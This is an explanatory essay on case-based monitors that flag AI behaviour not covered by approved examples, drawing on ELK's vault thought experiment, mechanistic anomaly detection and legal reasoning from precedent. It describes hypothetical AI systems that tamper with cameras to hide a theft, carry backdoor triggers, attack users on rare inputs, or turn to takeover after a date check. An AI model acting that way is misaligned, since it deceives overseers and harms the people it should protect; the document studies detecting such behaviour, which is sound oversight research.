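# Treating novel AI behaviour as unprecedented: when approved cases do not explain what a model does

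## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to be unprecedented?

People who oversee an AI model can keep a file of examples of its behaviour that they have examined and approved, and compare new behaviour with them. A case-based monitor automates this comparison and raises an alarm when the approved examples do not cover or explain what the model does. Such behaviour is unprecedented, which means only that nobody has yet decided a case like it. It may be harmful, harmless, or better than anything in the file.

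### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a thought experiment in which an AI protects a diamond in a building full of sensors, locks and other machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the cameras will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage people would rate as good. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, so people judge them by the final picture and approve if it shows the diamond on its pedestal.

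Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and every approved example comes from a night when nobody tried to steal anything. Then a thief breaks in, and the AI stops the theft by working the doors and shutters in a way it has never used before. On a later night another thief gets away with the diamond, but the cameras still show it in place because someone has tampered with them. Neither night has a precedent among the approved examples and the footage looks the same on both, but only the second is bad. Paul Christiano raised this problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Mark Xu. He warned that if the training data contain no robberies, a monitor may treat a creative defence with the same suspicion as tampering.

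The vault stands in for more serious situations. Xu explained in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that the diamond represents a person who is happy, healthy and alive. The cameras represent whatever evidence people have of this.

Rewarding the AI for correctly answering "Is the diamond still there?" may not solve this problem, because people can only mark its answers in situations they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two systems that would get full marks in all of those situations. One reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, and the other reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool the person, which is when the answer matters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on feedback about behaviour alone cannot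 guarantee an honest model, even if every piece of feedback is correct. Such training might still work much of the time, but the theorem gives overseers a reason to examine how a model arrived at an output as well as the output itself.

### What a model was trained on and what someone approved

A neural network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. In the simplest kind of training, each example pairs an input with the output the developers want, such as a photograph with the label "aeroplane". A training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs are close to the wanted ones across the whole set of examples. A model may be trained on thousands or millions of examples, and quite possibly nobody has looked at most of them.

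A sanctioned case is an example of the model's behaviour that someone with the authority to do so has examined and approved. The case base consists of these cases and any that the same people have examined and forbidden. Behaviour is unprecedented if the case base contains no decision to approve or forbid it. New behaviour that matches a forbidden case is therefore not unprecedented, because someone has already considered and refused it.

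Training can instil behaviour that no overseer would have approved. An attacker might create a backdoor by adding doctored pictures to the training data, so that the network answers "aeroplane" whenever a small checkerboard pattern appears in a corner. The network then gives some "aeroplane" answers because it detects wings and a fuselage, and others because it detects the checkerboard. The training data explain both, since they include the doctored pictures. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore compares new behaviour with a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally. Older methods trace a behaviour to the training examples that caused it, whereas this method tests whether "any trusted sample" can explain it. The defender has no access to the training data.

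Other researchers use the training data as the standard. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built detectors that flag behaviour in a test environment when it differs substantially from behaviour in the training environment. They wanted to catch models that respond to factors their supervisors do not know about. This standard is reasonable if someone has vetted the training environment, but otherwise the detector will classify a backdoor as normal.

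Cases can also be approved by mistake, because approval depends on somebody's judgement. The Alignment Research Center's proposal allows for a small share of bad cases even in a carefully prepared set, such as a few recordings in which the diamond only appeared to be safe.

### New inputs, new outputs and new reasons

Xu explained the idea of a monitor to Filan using the example of a widget factory. The owner cannot define a bad widget but knows that the average widget is good. So the factory measures every widget and holds back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This method is attractive for AI because it does not require a list of possible defects, and nobody can list every way a model might go wrong. The owner still has to choose what to measure, and for a model there are at least three candidates.

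**The input can be new**, meaning that the model meets a situation unlike those in its examples. For the vault AI, this is the first thief. For a model whose examples all date from before 2024, a later date could be enough. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution.

**A new output** is something the model has not done before, such as the vault AI working the doors and shutters in an unfamiliar order. The situation may or may not also be new.

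**A familiar output can have a new cause.** The result looks like the approved ones, but a different internal process produced it. The checkerboard "aeroplane" is one example, and the vault AI's prediction of a diamond on camera is another when that prediction is based on tampering. The Alignment Research Center gives a more everyday example from language models. A model could write the same wrong answer to a factual question for a character in a story either because it lacks the right answer or because it has inferred that the character would not know it.

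Christiano points out that a model can process an unusual input normally and an innocuous one abnormally. Xu gives the example of a model that has learned to add. When it receives two numbers larger than any in its training, it adds them by the same algorithm as before. Xu also considered a model that attacks its users on one in a billion or one in a trillion inputs, all drawn from the same source as its training examples. A monitor that examined only inputs would flag the addition but have no grounds to flag the attack. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag an output when the process behind it differs from the process behind the trusted outputs, though whether anyone can do this reliably is a separate question.

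Even then, someone has to say which part of the process counts. Filan raised this with Xu using a deliberately absurd example. The vault AI normally protects the diamond by building walls, but one day the devil appears and announces that the only way to keep it safe is to win a game of chess, which the AI has never had to think about. Xu agreed that this was probably a new mechanism. In the last step, though, the cameras still show a diamond because there is one in front of them. Xu wanted the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but allowed it to be there "for any reason". A monitor that checked only the last step would let the chess game pass and still flag the tampering. Xu acknowledged that the distinction might not make sense once stated precisely. But without some distinction of this kind, calling the AI's behaviour unprecedented is not very informative, since almost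 anything a model does is new in some respect and familiar in others.

### Novelty and harm

Whether a behaviour has a precedent and whether it does harm are separate matters, and the vault can supply an example of every combination.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Precedented** | Nobody comes near the vault, the diamond stays where it is, and the cameras show it. | An examiner once approved footage of a convincing fake by mistake, and the AI now lets a thief make the same swap. |
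| **Unprecedented** | The AI stops a thief by a method that appears in no approved example. | Someone tampers with the cameras, and they go on showing a diamond that has gone. |

Training tends to preserve errors like the mistaken approval, so the example is less contrived than it may look. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a person labels even one example wrongly, training will favour a system that reproduces the mistake over one that gives the true answer, because reproducing the mistake fits the data better. A case-based monitor does not protect against this, because an approved case covers the behaviour.

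Unprecedented harm has occurred in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Staff then used the failures to build new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. In this report's terms, behaviour that no decided case had covered became a set of decided cases of forbidden behaviour.

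The AI's new method of stopping a thief is an example of beneficial novelty, which is behaviour that no approved case covers but that the people who approve cases would endorse if they understood it. Xu gave Filan an example with higher stakes, in which a meteor is heading for Earth and the only hope is for an AI to do something no one has tried. People would want the AI to go ahead, but they would not want it to use the meteor as a distraction and start a rebellion. Both responses would be new, and Filan doubted that any notion of a "reasoning mechanism" could distinguish them.

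A monitor can therefore make two kinds of error. It can flag harmless behaviour, which is a false alarm, or pass harmful behaviour, which is a miss. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. Better detection of novelty alone will not remove these errors. Even a monitor that detected perfectly whether a sanctioned case covered a behaviour would still flag the new defence, which is harmless, and pass the familiar swap, which is harmful.

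Attempts to reduce misses also tend to produce false alarms. Filan described an AI that checks the date each morning, behaves well if the date is before day 50, and otherwise tries to take over the world. Training stops at day 40. In one sense day 50 brings nothing new, because the AI runs the same check as always. Xu replied that any honest explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to mention that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer holds and the monitor should raise an alarm. But Xu went on to admit that the same rule would flag a harmless model the first time it encountered the year 2024.

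How many false alarms this causes depends on how much situations have changed since the examples were collected. Xu estimated that if new situations come from the same source as a million clean examples, a monitor can flag everything it has not seen before with a false alarm rate of about one in a million. No such estimate holds once the situations themselves begin to change.

### Where the idea comes from

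The idea of a case-based monitor draws on two sources. The first is research on AI and law. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) proposed treating a model's training data as legal cases, with each example's features as the facts and its label as the verdict. They could then explain a model's decision as a lawyer might, by citing similar past cases and discussing the differences. Several groups have since adopted this approach, including van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024). Their *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* tests how consistent real datasets are with their own precedents and shows that a finite set of cases can leave some new cases undecided. The second source is Christiano and Xu's 2022 proposal to find the normal reason for a model's output and check whether it still applies.

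These traditions use "explain" in different senses. Prakken and Ratsma assume no access to the inside of the model, and they say their method shows how a decision can be justified, not how the model reached it. Christiano and Xu want to know how the model reached it. The two approaches could easily disagree about the night of the tampering. If the recorded facts of each case are what the cameras show, the approved cases justify the verdict "safe" as fully that night as on any night without tampering. They fail to explain the verdict only in Christiano and Xu's sense, because the picture in those cases came from a diamond rather than from tampering.

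## How do courts tell whether an earlier case covers a new one, and what do they do when none does?

In England, the United States and other common law countries, judges' past decisions form part of the law. A precedent is a court's decision on a disputed question of law. Since no two sets of facts are identical, later courts have to follow it when the facts before them are the same in the respects that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, explains how courts decide which respects matter and why theorists disagree about what the courts are doing.

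Most lawsuits set no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened. The two nights at the vault differ in the same way. When someone tampers with the cameras, everyone agrees that losing the diamond is bad, but nobody knows it is gone, and precedent cannot help until somebody finds out. The AI's new way of stopping a thief is closer to the problem that judges face, because even an overseer who knew exactly which doors and shutters the AI had moved would still have to decide whether the earlier approvals covered it.

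### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A judgment in a common law court usually sets out the facts, identifies the legal question, gives reasons, makes a ruling and announces who has won. The ruling is the part that binds later courts. Lawyers call it the ratio decidendi, or ratio for short, and call the judge's other remarks obiter dicta.

The Stanford entry illustrates this with a breach of trust. A trustee, who looks after property for a beneficiary, wrongly gives it to someone who doesn't know about the breach. The beneficiary sues to get it back, arguing that the recipient received trust property, that the transfer was a breach of trust, and that the recipient paid nothing. The recipient replies that the trustee had good title to the property and the legal power to transfer it, and that she acted in good faith. If the court finds for the beneficiary, the ratio is that a person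 who receives trust property through a breach of trust, and has not paid for it, must give it back.

In a later case, another recipient has also paid nothing, but she has used the property as security for a loan. Her case falls within the ratio. The later court can still decide in her favour by distinguishing the earlier case, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference. The court might rule that a recipient may keep the property if she has relied on it in a way that would leave her worse off if she had to return it. The beneficiary could then claim the property's value from the trustee instead.

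Courts face two formal limits when they distinguish an earlier case. The new ruling must keep every factor in the old ratio, so it can only narrow the ratio by adding conditions. It must also leave the result of the old case intact. The ruling about the loan satisfies both limits. It still includes the trust property, the breach and the lack of payment, and the first recipient would still lose under it because she had not relied on the gift. The court could not let the second recipient keep the property merely because she acted in good faith, since the first recipient also did, and such a ruling would imply that the first court was wrong.

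Some courts can overrule an earlier decision they think was wrong, and the decision then stops binding anyone. They generally want a stronger reason than ordinary disagreement, for example that the decision was plainly wrong. Every court can distinguish an earlier decision, even one it may not overrule, as England's Court of Appeal may do with decisions of the country's highest court.

A reviewer could use both moves at the vault. Suppose an examiner has approved the AI's practice of locking the main door at closing time, and one evening the AI locks it with a cleaner inside. The reviewer can flag this without overturning the earlier approval, because nobody was inside on the approved nights. The mistaken approval of a convincing fake is harder to handle. If a thief repeats the swap, the new case has no relevant difference from the approved one, so the reviewer can object only by overruling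 the approval. Developers who build a case-based monitor would have to decide who may overrule approvals.

They would also need a reason for honouring approvals that they now regard as mistakes. One argument for following precedent is that fairness requires courts to treat like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this for questions that had more than one permissible answer, but denies that equality is a reason to repeat an error. Predictability is a better argument, since people can plan their lives if they can work out what a court will decide. The users of a monitor also have some interest in predictability, but it seems unlikely to justify accepting a second stolen diamond.

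### How widely does a precedent reach?

In 1932 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a ginger beer manufacturer could be liable to a woman who had no contract with it. She said she had fallen ill after drinking its ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ginger beer could accurately be described as a drink, a consumable, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure people if someone makes it carelessly, and each description produces a different precedent. A precedent about drinks would not help a man who catches a skin disease from badly made underwear, but one about articles for human use would, and judges applied the case to just such a man a few years later.

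Lawyers choose between the descriptions by reading the judgment as a whole, since the court's reasons usually support one level of generality better than another. The result alone does not show which facts were "material", though some theorists have hoped to identify them without using the court's own account. The Stanford entry shows this with the trust case. The recipient paid nothing, so she also paid less than a reasonable price and less than the best price the trustee could have obtained, and any of these three facts could be the one that mattered.

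This is a serious problem for a case base, because an approval need not come with reasons. When Prakken and Ratsma treat training data as legal cases, each case has facts and a verdict but no written judgment. Suppose an approved case shows the vault AI lowering a steel shutter over a window. The examiner may have approved the lowering of shutters, the use of barriers, or any means of keeping intruders away from the diamond. The AI's new defence against the thief is unprecedented on the narrowest reading. The widest reading covers it, but would also cover filling the vault with poison gas. Examiners could help by recording why they approved each case, although lawyers' experience suggests people will disagree about the recorded reasons too.

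### What does an earlier decision commit later courts to?

Even when everyone agrees on a case's ratio, theorists disagree about what a ratio is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three accounts.

On the rules account, a court that decides a case lays down a rule, much as a legislature does. In the trust case, the rule is that anyone who receives trust property through a breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it. This account fits the idea of a binding ratio but makes distinguishing look odd. A rule is meant to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences, yet even the most junior court may narrow a higher court's rule if it finds a suitable difference.

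The principles account holds that the justification for a decision is what binds later courts. This easily explains distinguishing, since a justification that holds for one set of facts may not hold for another. But courts also distinguish cases in which the earlier justification still applies and the new facts outweigh it. The account also does not easily explain why analogies do not bind courts, since an analogy may rest on the same justification.

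Lamond himself thinks a precedent records a decision about the balance of reasons. The court in the trust case decided that the reasons favouring the beneficiary outweighed those favouring the recipient, and later courts must treat that judgement as correct. They may reach a different result only if the new facts supply a better argument against the earlier outcome than the earlier facts alone did. The philosopher John Horty has modelled this idea formally. The idea depends on judges being able to compare reasons, which the legal theorist Larry Alexander thinks is not generally possible.

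What a monitor treats as already approved would depend on which account of precedent it uses. Suppose locking the vault door at closing time has been approved. If the approval is a rule, it covers locking that door at that hour and perhaps nothing else. If the monitor goes by the principle behind the approval, it covers anything that secures the diamond without hurting anyone, which might include the new defence against the thief. If the approval is a judgement about the balance of reasons, it establishes that the diamond's safety outweighs the inconvenience of a locked door, but leaves open whether safety also outweighs shutting a person in.

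Alexander and Emily Sherwin go further and doubt that reasoning by analogy is a distinct kind of reasoning. In *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008) they argue that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge who calls two cases similar must be relying on something else to pick out the similarities that count. If the judge relies on a rule, the rule determines the decision. If the judge relies on intuition, the earlier case does not really constrain the decision. They also think the formal limits on distinguishing are illusory, because a judge can always reword a ruling to satisfy them. According to Stevens's *Reasoning by Precedent* (2018), they would abolish distinguishing altogether. To show how easily a determined person can find a difference, Stevens describes a cruel parent who rewards one child for cleaning her room, punishes the other for the same thing,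 and claims to be consistent because one of them has a missing tooth.

Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, replies that the sceptics' objections apply equally to rules. Judgments rarely state their rules explicitly, so a judge has to extract them, which also takes a sense of what is relevant. Rigoni argues that a skill is not arbitrary just because nobody can put it into words. Some methods of tracking a fly ball in baseball work and others do not, whether or not the fielder can explain them. Rigoni also objects that rule theorists ignore distinguishing, which judges do routinely. Stevens is more conciliatory, accepting that judges keep some discretion on any realistic account but arguing that comparing the cases directly helps them see both the best argument for following a precedent and the possible reasons for departing from it.

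The reply seems right about judges, who have similar training and must publish reasons that others can criticise. It is less reassuring about software monitors, which compare cases by some measure of similarity. If that measure gives weight to missing teeth, a monitor's verdicts will be as arbitrary as the parent's. Someone has to choose the measure, or at least check what the monitor has learned to use.

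### Deciding on the merits

When no earlier case has settled a question, lawyers call it a question of first impression. A court still has to answer it, and France's Civil Code forbids judges to refuse on the ground that the law is silent. The court hears arguments on the merits and decides which side has the stronger argument.

Earlier decisions still matter as analogies. If the law lets people consent to a tattoo, that is a strong argument for letting them consent to decorative branding. Boxing is a weaker analogy for sadomasochism, even though both involve deliberate harm, because only a fairly abstract description fits both. Whether two things are analogous also depends on the question, so a knife resembles a gun if the issue is weapons but a teaspoon if the issue is cutlery.

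Unlike precedents, analogies do not bind courts. Lamond (2006), in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, adds that an earlier case has no weight as an analogy if the court finds its rationale unconvincing. Such a case may still bind courts within its own scope, but they need not extend it. Overseers could likewise apply a doubtful approval to the behaviour it plainly covers without extending it to other behaviour.

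Sometimes the merits are evenly balanced. When someone innocently buys stolen goods, either the buyer or the original owner has to lose, though neither did anything wrong. Some legal systems let the buyer keep the goods and others return them to the owner. The law settles certain deadlocks with what the Stanford entry calls a closure rule, which decides for one side, such as the defendant in a criminal trial.

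An overseer who reviewed the vault AI's new defence on its merits would ask whether it kept the diamond safe and whether it hurt anyone, and would give its novelty no weight either way. But she would need to understand what happened, and Christiano and colleagues were worried about plans too complicated for anyone to follow.

### Giving the benefit of the doubt

Criminal courts have less freedom, because the principle of legality bars them from punishing a person for something that was not a crime when the person did it. The principle is meant to let people find out in advance what the law forbids, and to stop officials from inventing offences for people they dislike. If no law covered the conduct at the time, the accused goes free, however bad the conduct was.

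The legality principle does not require an earlier case with the same facts. For a long time, English law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, lawyers increasingly regarded this doctrine as archaic, and according to the Stanford entry, nobody proposed extending it to unmarried couples. The House of Lords abandoned the doctrine in 1991 and upheld a husband's conviction for attempted rape. In 1995, the European Court of Human Rights found that convictions of this kind did not violate the legality principle, because by then the change was reasonably foreseeable.

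American officials get a similar benefit of the doubt in civil suits. A person can sue a state official for violating their constitutional rights, but under the doctrine of qualified immunity the official does not owe damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. Judges disagree about how closely an earlier case must match.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002) concerned Larry Hope, an Alabama prisoner whom guards twice handcuffed to a hitching post in 1995. By his account, the second time he was left shirtless in the sun for about seven hours, with water only once or twice and no bathroom breaks. A federal appeals court agreed that this was unconstitutional but gave the guards immunity because no earlier case had "materially similar" facts. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that officials can know they are breaking the law "even in novel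 factual circumstances", and that the question was whether the guards had fair warning from existing law. A court had already condemned handcuffing prisoners to fences and cells for long periods in a 1974 decision. The majority saw no reason to treat a hitching post differently, and said the appeals court had relied too rigidly on factual similarity.

In a footnote, the majority noted that courts elsewhere had apparently decided no similar cases, presumably because Alabama was the only state that authorized hitching posts in its prisons. The lack of precedent reflected how rare the practice was and had little to do with whether it was acceptable. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought that the law had not been clearly established and that the majority was blaming the three guards in the suit for things Hope had never accused them of.

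In *Zorn v. Linton* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court asked for a closer match between the earlier case and the new one. Shela Linton had joined a sit-in at the Vermont state capitol in 2015 and refused to leave when the building closed. A police sergeant, Jacob Zorn, twisted her arm behind her back and put pressure on her wrist to make her stand. She said this caused lasting injuries. An appeals court let her suit proceed because it read an earlier decision as establishing that police may not gratuitously use painful holds on passively resisting protesters. The Supreme Court reversed. It said this principle was too general, because it did not specify when such force is gratuitous, and that no earlier case had condemned a routine wristlock on a protester after a warning. Three justices dissented. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the officers in the earlier case had also given warnings, and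 that the majority was in effect asking Linton to find a factually identical case.

The argument about the snail applies here too, with more at stake. The more narrowly a court describes the earlier cases, the fewer new ones they cover, and the more often the outcome depends on the default. A default can also preserve the gap it was meant to fill. The Court gave Zorn immunity without deciding whether his use of force was constitutional, so there may still be no precedent when another officer does the same thing. A monitor that quietly passed every uncovered behaviour would have the same defect, because nobody would decide the new cases and the case base would never grow to include them.

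### Holding novelty against the newcomer

Some judges treat the lack of a precedent as evidence that something is wrong. The best-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). After a series of accounting scandals, Congress had created a board to regulate the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission appointed the board's members but could dismiss them only for good cause, and the parties agreed that the president faced the same limit in dismissing the commissioners. The Court had previously accepted one layer of protection between the president and an official, but it called two layers "a new situation" and found them unconstitutional by five votes to four. The board survived, but its members lost their extra protection.

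The majority's main argument was that a president who cannot hold officials to account cannot make sure that they carry out the law. But it also wrote that perhaps "the most telling indication" of a severe constitutional problem was the lack of historical precedent for the board. *Debunking Antinovelty* (Litman, 2017) traces the history of this idea. In 1992 the Court merely observed that a law it was striking down appeared to be unique. By 1997 it was offering novelty as a reason, arguing that if earlier Congresses had avoided using an attractive power, they had probably believed they did not have it. Lawyers noticed, and in the 2012 challenge to the requirement that Americans buy health insurance, the states' opening brief used the word "unprecedented" 21 times.

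Litman argues that the inference is bad because Congress has many reasons for not passing a law. A bill needs approval from both houses and usually the president, and for thirty years Congress had passed no more than 7 percent of the bills introduced. The problem a law addresses may not have existed before, or nobody may have thought of the solution. The Court accepted this sort of explanation in 2011, when it allowed an unusual kind of lawsuit between two parts of a state government. The suit was new because the conditions for it rarely arose, so its novelty was no evidence either way about whether it was constitutional.

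A second defence of the Court's reasoning is that Congress has already exceeded its proper powers, and that although judges cannot realistically undo decades of legislation, they can refuse to let Congress go further without a serious justification. This defence does not depend on what earlier Congresses believed. The law professor Randy Barnett summed it up as "this far and no further". A cautious overseer might take a similar view of an AI whose approved behaviour already seems risky enough.

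Litman replies that the resulting line is arbitrary. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the novel structure of a consumer protection agency was unconstitutional even if it reduced the president's power no more than arrangements the Supreme Court had already allowed. A rule against new kinds of law might also have prevented the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. And judges cannot tell whether a law is new until they decide how to describe the old ones. In the accounting case, the majority described the tradition as a single layer of job protection, so it considered two layers new. The dissenters described the tradition as shielding officials from presidential control, so they did not consider the board new.

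Litman's article also shows that courts use novelty in several ways. Sometimes it is one consideration among many. Sometimes it determines the starting presumption, which favours a familiar law and counts against a new one. In a few cases about individual rights, which Litman sets aside as raising separate questions, the Court has treated the fact that a law is unusual as a reason to consider it especially carefully. Designers of a monitor have the same options. They can add novelty to an overall risk score, block anything new until someone justifies it, or use novelty only to decide what a person should look at first.

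Litman thinks novelty should play only a minor role. Once judges have found a law unconstitutional on other grounds, its uniqueness may reassure them that striking it down will not invalidate many other laws. The Supreme Court has not followed this approach. The full appeals court set aside the 2016 decision about the consumer agency, but in 2020 the Supreme Court found the agency's structure unconstitutional and repeated its remark about historical precedent.

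### Historical analogues for gun laws

The Court gave precedent an even larger role in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), which struck down a New York law that required people to show a special need before they could carry a concealed handgun in public. If the text of the Second Amendment covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction is consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. If no earlier law is similar enough, the restriction is unconstitutional even if it would do good.

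Justice Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, said that the government needed a historical analogue but not a "historical twin". He said courts should compare how and why the old and new laws burden armed self-defence. If a problem has existed since the eighteenth century and earlier legislators never addressed it with a similar law, he counted that as evidence against the modern law. He allowed that new technology or an unprecedented social concern may call for a more flexible comparison. This approach is more careful than the general suspicion of novelty that Litman criticises, because courts must consider whether earlier legislators ever faced the problem.

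Lower courts struggled with the test. In 2023 a federal appeals court used it to strike down a law that bars people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns, because it could find no close enough historical match. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that some courts had misunderstood the earlier cases, which required a modern law to be consistent with the principles behind the tradition and did not describe "a law trapped in amber". Early American laws had required people suspected of future violence to post a bond, and had punished those who went about armed to terrify others. Roberts drew from these laws the principle that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's safety. Thomas dissented, arguing that none of the old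 laws imposed a comparable burden for a comparable reason.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the result and argued that the stricter approach, which demands a specific early counterpart for each modern law, assumes that early legislatures used all the power they had. She called this a "use it or lose it" view of their authority. Her argument is close to Litman's objection. But courts that look for principles must again decide how broadly to state them, and Barrett warned that a principle could be so broad that it left little of the right.

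The change did not end the disagreements. In 2023 the appeals court based in Philadelphia held that the federal ban on gun possession by people with serious convictions could not apply to a man who had once lied to obtain food stamps. The same month, the appeals court based in St. Louis rejected a challenge to the ban from a man convicted of selling drugs, and said that courts did not need to examine each offender separately. After *Rahimi* the Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider, and both reached the same results. Both considered much the same historical laws, but the St. Louis court read them as showing a broad power to disarm whole categories of people, while the Philadelphia court wanted a closer resemblance between those categories and the man in the case.

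### Choosing a default for a monitor

A monitor that finds no approved case for a behaviour is in the position of a court that finds no precedent. Whether to stop the model or let it continue then depends on a default rule, and American law uses opposite defaults in different areas. A suit against a police officer usually fails if there is no close enough precedent, but a gun law is struck down if it has no historical analogue.

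Developers cannot simply borrow one of these defaults, because the reasons behind it may not apply to AI models. The legality principle protects people from punishments they could not have foreseen, but flagging a model's action is not a punishment. If the alarm only brings someone to look, the check may take just a few minutes. An alarm that freezes the doors while a thief is in the building could do more harm.

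A presumption against novelty needs some reason to think that the behaviour, if it were acceptable, would have turned up before. There is no such reason at the vault, because every approved example comes from a night without a thief. The new defence's absence from the file is therefore almost no evidence against it. The absence would be stronger evidence if the AI had already dealt with fifty thieves in the same few ways and then did something else with the fifty-first. An overseer might still want to flag the new defence the first time, because losing a diamond is worse than wasting an inspection. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on how bad each mistake would be, and it holds only while inspections take little effort and new behaviour is rare.

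## Can "covered by precedent" be given an exact definition?

Courts have no agreed test for whether an earlier case covers a new one. Researchers in AI and law have been trying to write one since the 1980s, first as programs that argue from past cases and then as mathematics. Their work is now exact enough for a computer to check the answer. But someone must first decide which features of a case matter and which outcome each of them favours, and if those choices are wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

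### Programs that argue from cases

Most of this work descends from HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built to argue about American trade secrets law. HYPO described each dispute with thirteen dimensions, as Bench-Capon explains in *HYPO'S Legacy*. A dimension is a feature whose values range from most favourable for one side to most favourable for the other. One dimension was the number of outsiders to whom the company had voluntarily disclosed its secret. Another ranked the company's security measures on eight points.

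Dimensions were a way to handle cases that look nothing alike. In one famous line of decisions, courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, since all of them were dangerous but did not look it.

HYPO generated arguments in three steps. It cited a past case that one side had won, responded for the other side with differences between the cases and counterexamples, then gave the first side a rebuttal. It had only 33 cases, too few for statistical methods, and Rissland and Ashley wanted to model lawyers' reasoning anyway.

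Ashley later built CATO with Vincent Aleven to teach law students how to distinguish precedents. It replaced dimensions with 26 factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. Bribing a competitor's employee, for example, favours the company that lost its secret. Students also had to learn that many differences between cases do not help to distinguish a precedent. If the company won the earlier case, its opponent can escape that precedent only by pointing to a difference that makes the company's claim weaker in the new case.

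### The result model

The philosopher John Horty built a formal theory on this asymmetry in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). One version, the result model, uses only the facts and outcome of each earlier case, while the other, the reason model, also uses the grounds the court gave. Van Woerkom and colleagues use the result model because training examples, like many approvals, come without grounds.

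In the result model, a fact situation is a list of values, one for each dimension. A case is a fact situation with an outcome of 1 or 0, and a case base is a finite set of cases. For a monitor, 1 could mean approved and 0 forbidden. The values on each dimension have an order, written ⪯, where v ⪯ w means w favours outcome 1 at least as strongly as v does. The order is reversed for outcome 0, and ⪯ₛ is the order for outcome s.

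The remaining definitions follow from these. F and G are fact situations, F(d) is the value of F on dimension d, and C is a case base.

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strength order | F is at least as strong as G for outcome s, written G ⪯ₛ F, if G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) on every dimension d. |
| Forced outcome | C forces outcome s for F if C contains a case (G, s) with G ⪯ₛ F. |
| Consistency | C is consistent if there is no F for which it forces both 0 and 1. |
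| Completeness | C is complete if it forces 0 or 1 for every possible F. |
| Landmark | A case (F, s) in C is a landmark if the rest of C does not force s for F. |

A new case is covered by precedent if the case base forces an outcome for it, and otherwise it is unprecedented. Forcing is a fortiori reasoning. If certain facts were once enough for an outcome, then facts that favour it at least as strongly in every respect must be enough again. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) give cases that could consistently go either way a separate value, written as a question mark.

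Van Woerkom and colleagues added completeness and landmarks to the theory and proved that the landmarks alone force every outcome that the whole case base forces. This could save reviewers a lot of work, since a few landmarks may account for thousands of decisions.

### Age and prior offences

In their running example, a court judges whether people convicted of crimes are at high or low risk of reoffending. The only dimensions are age and number of prior offences, and in the model, being younger and having more priors both point towards high risk. If the court has judged a 30-year-old with 5 priors to be high risk, it must also judge a 24-year-old with 10 priors to be high risk.

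Being covered is different from being similar. The precedent covers the 24-year-old, although he differs a good deal from the person in it. It does not cover a 31-year-old with 5 priors, who is almost identical to that person, because the extra year counts slightly in his favour. A monitor that uses the result model therefore needs a list of dimensions and a direction for each one, rather than a general measure of similarity, which was the weak point in the comparison between judges and software.

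The table shows a small case base from van Woerkom and colleagues, with a seventh person whom nobody has judged yet. The last column applies their definitions to each person.

| Age | Prior offences | Judgement | What the other cases force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | Low risk | Nothing |
| 35 | 5 | Low risk | High risk |
| 45 | 4 | Low risk | Low risk |
| 30 | 2 | High risk | Nothing |
| 35 | 7 | High risk | High risk |
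| 40 | 3 | High risk | Low risk |
| 45 | 7 | None yet | Nothing |

No case forces an outcome for the 45-year-old with 7 priors, because he is older than everyone judged high risk and has more priors than everyone judged low risk. The case base is also inconsistent, because the 35-year-old with 5 priors got a more lenient judgement than the 40-year-old with 3. The 35-year-old with 7 priors is not a landmark, because the judgement about the 40-year-old already forces his.

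Judging more people would not remove all the gaps. Van Woerkom and colleagues proved that no finite case base is complete on these two dimensions. For any case base, they construct a new person as follows:

Age = 1 + the highest age among the high-risk cases

Priors = 1 + the highest number of priors among the low-risk cases

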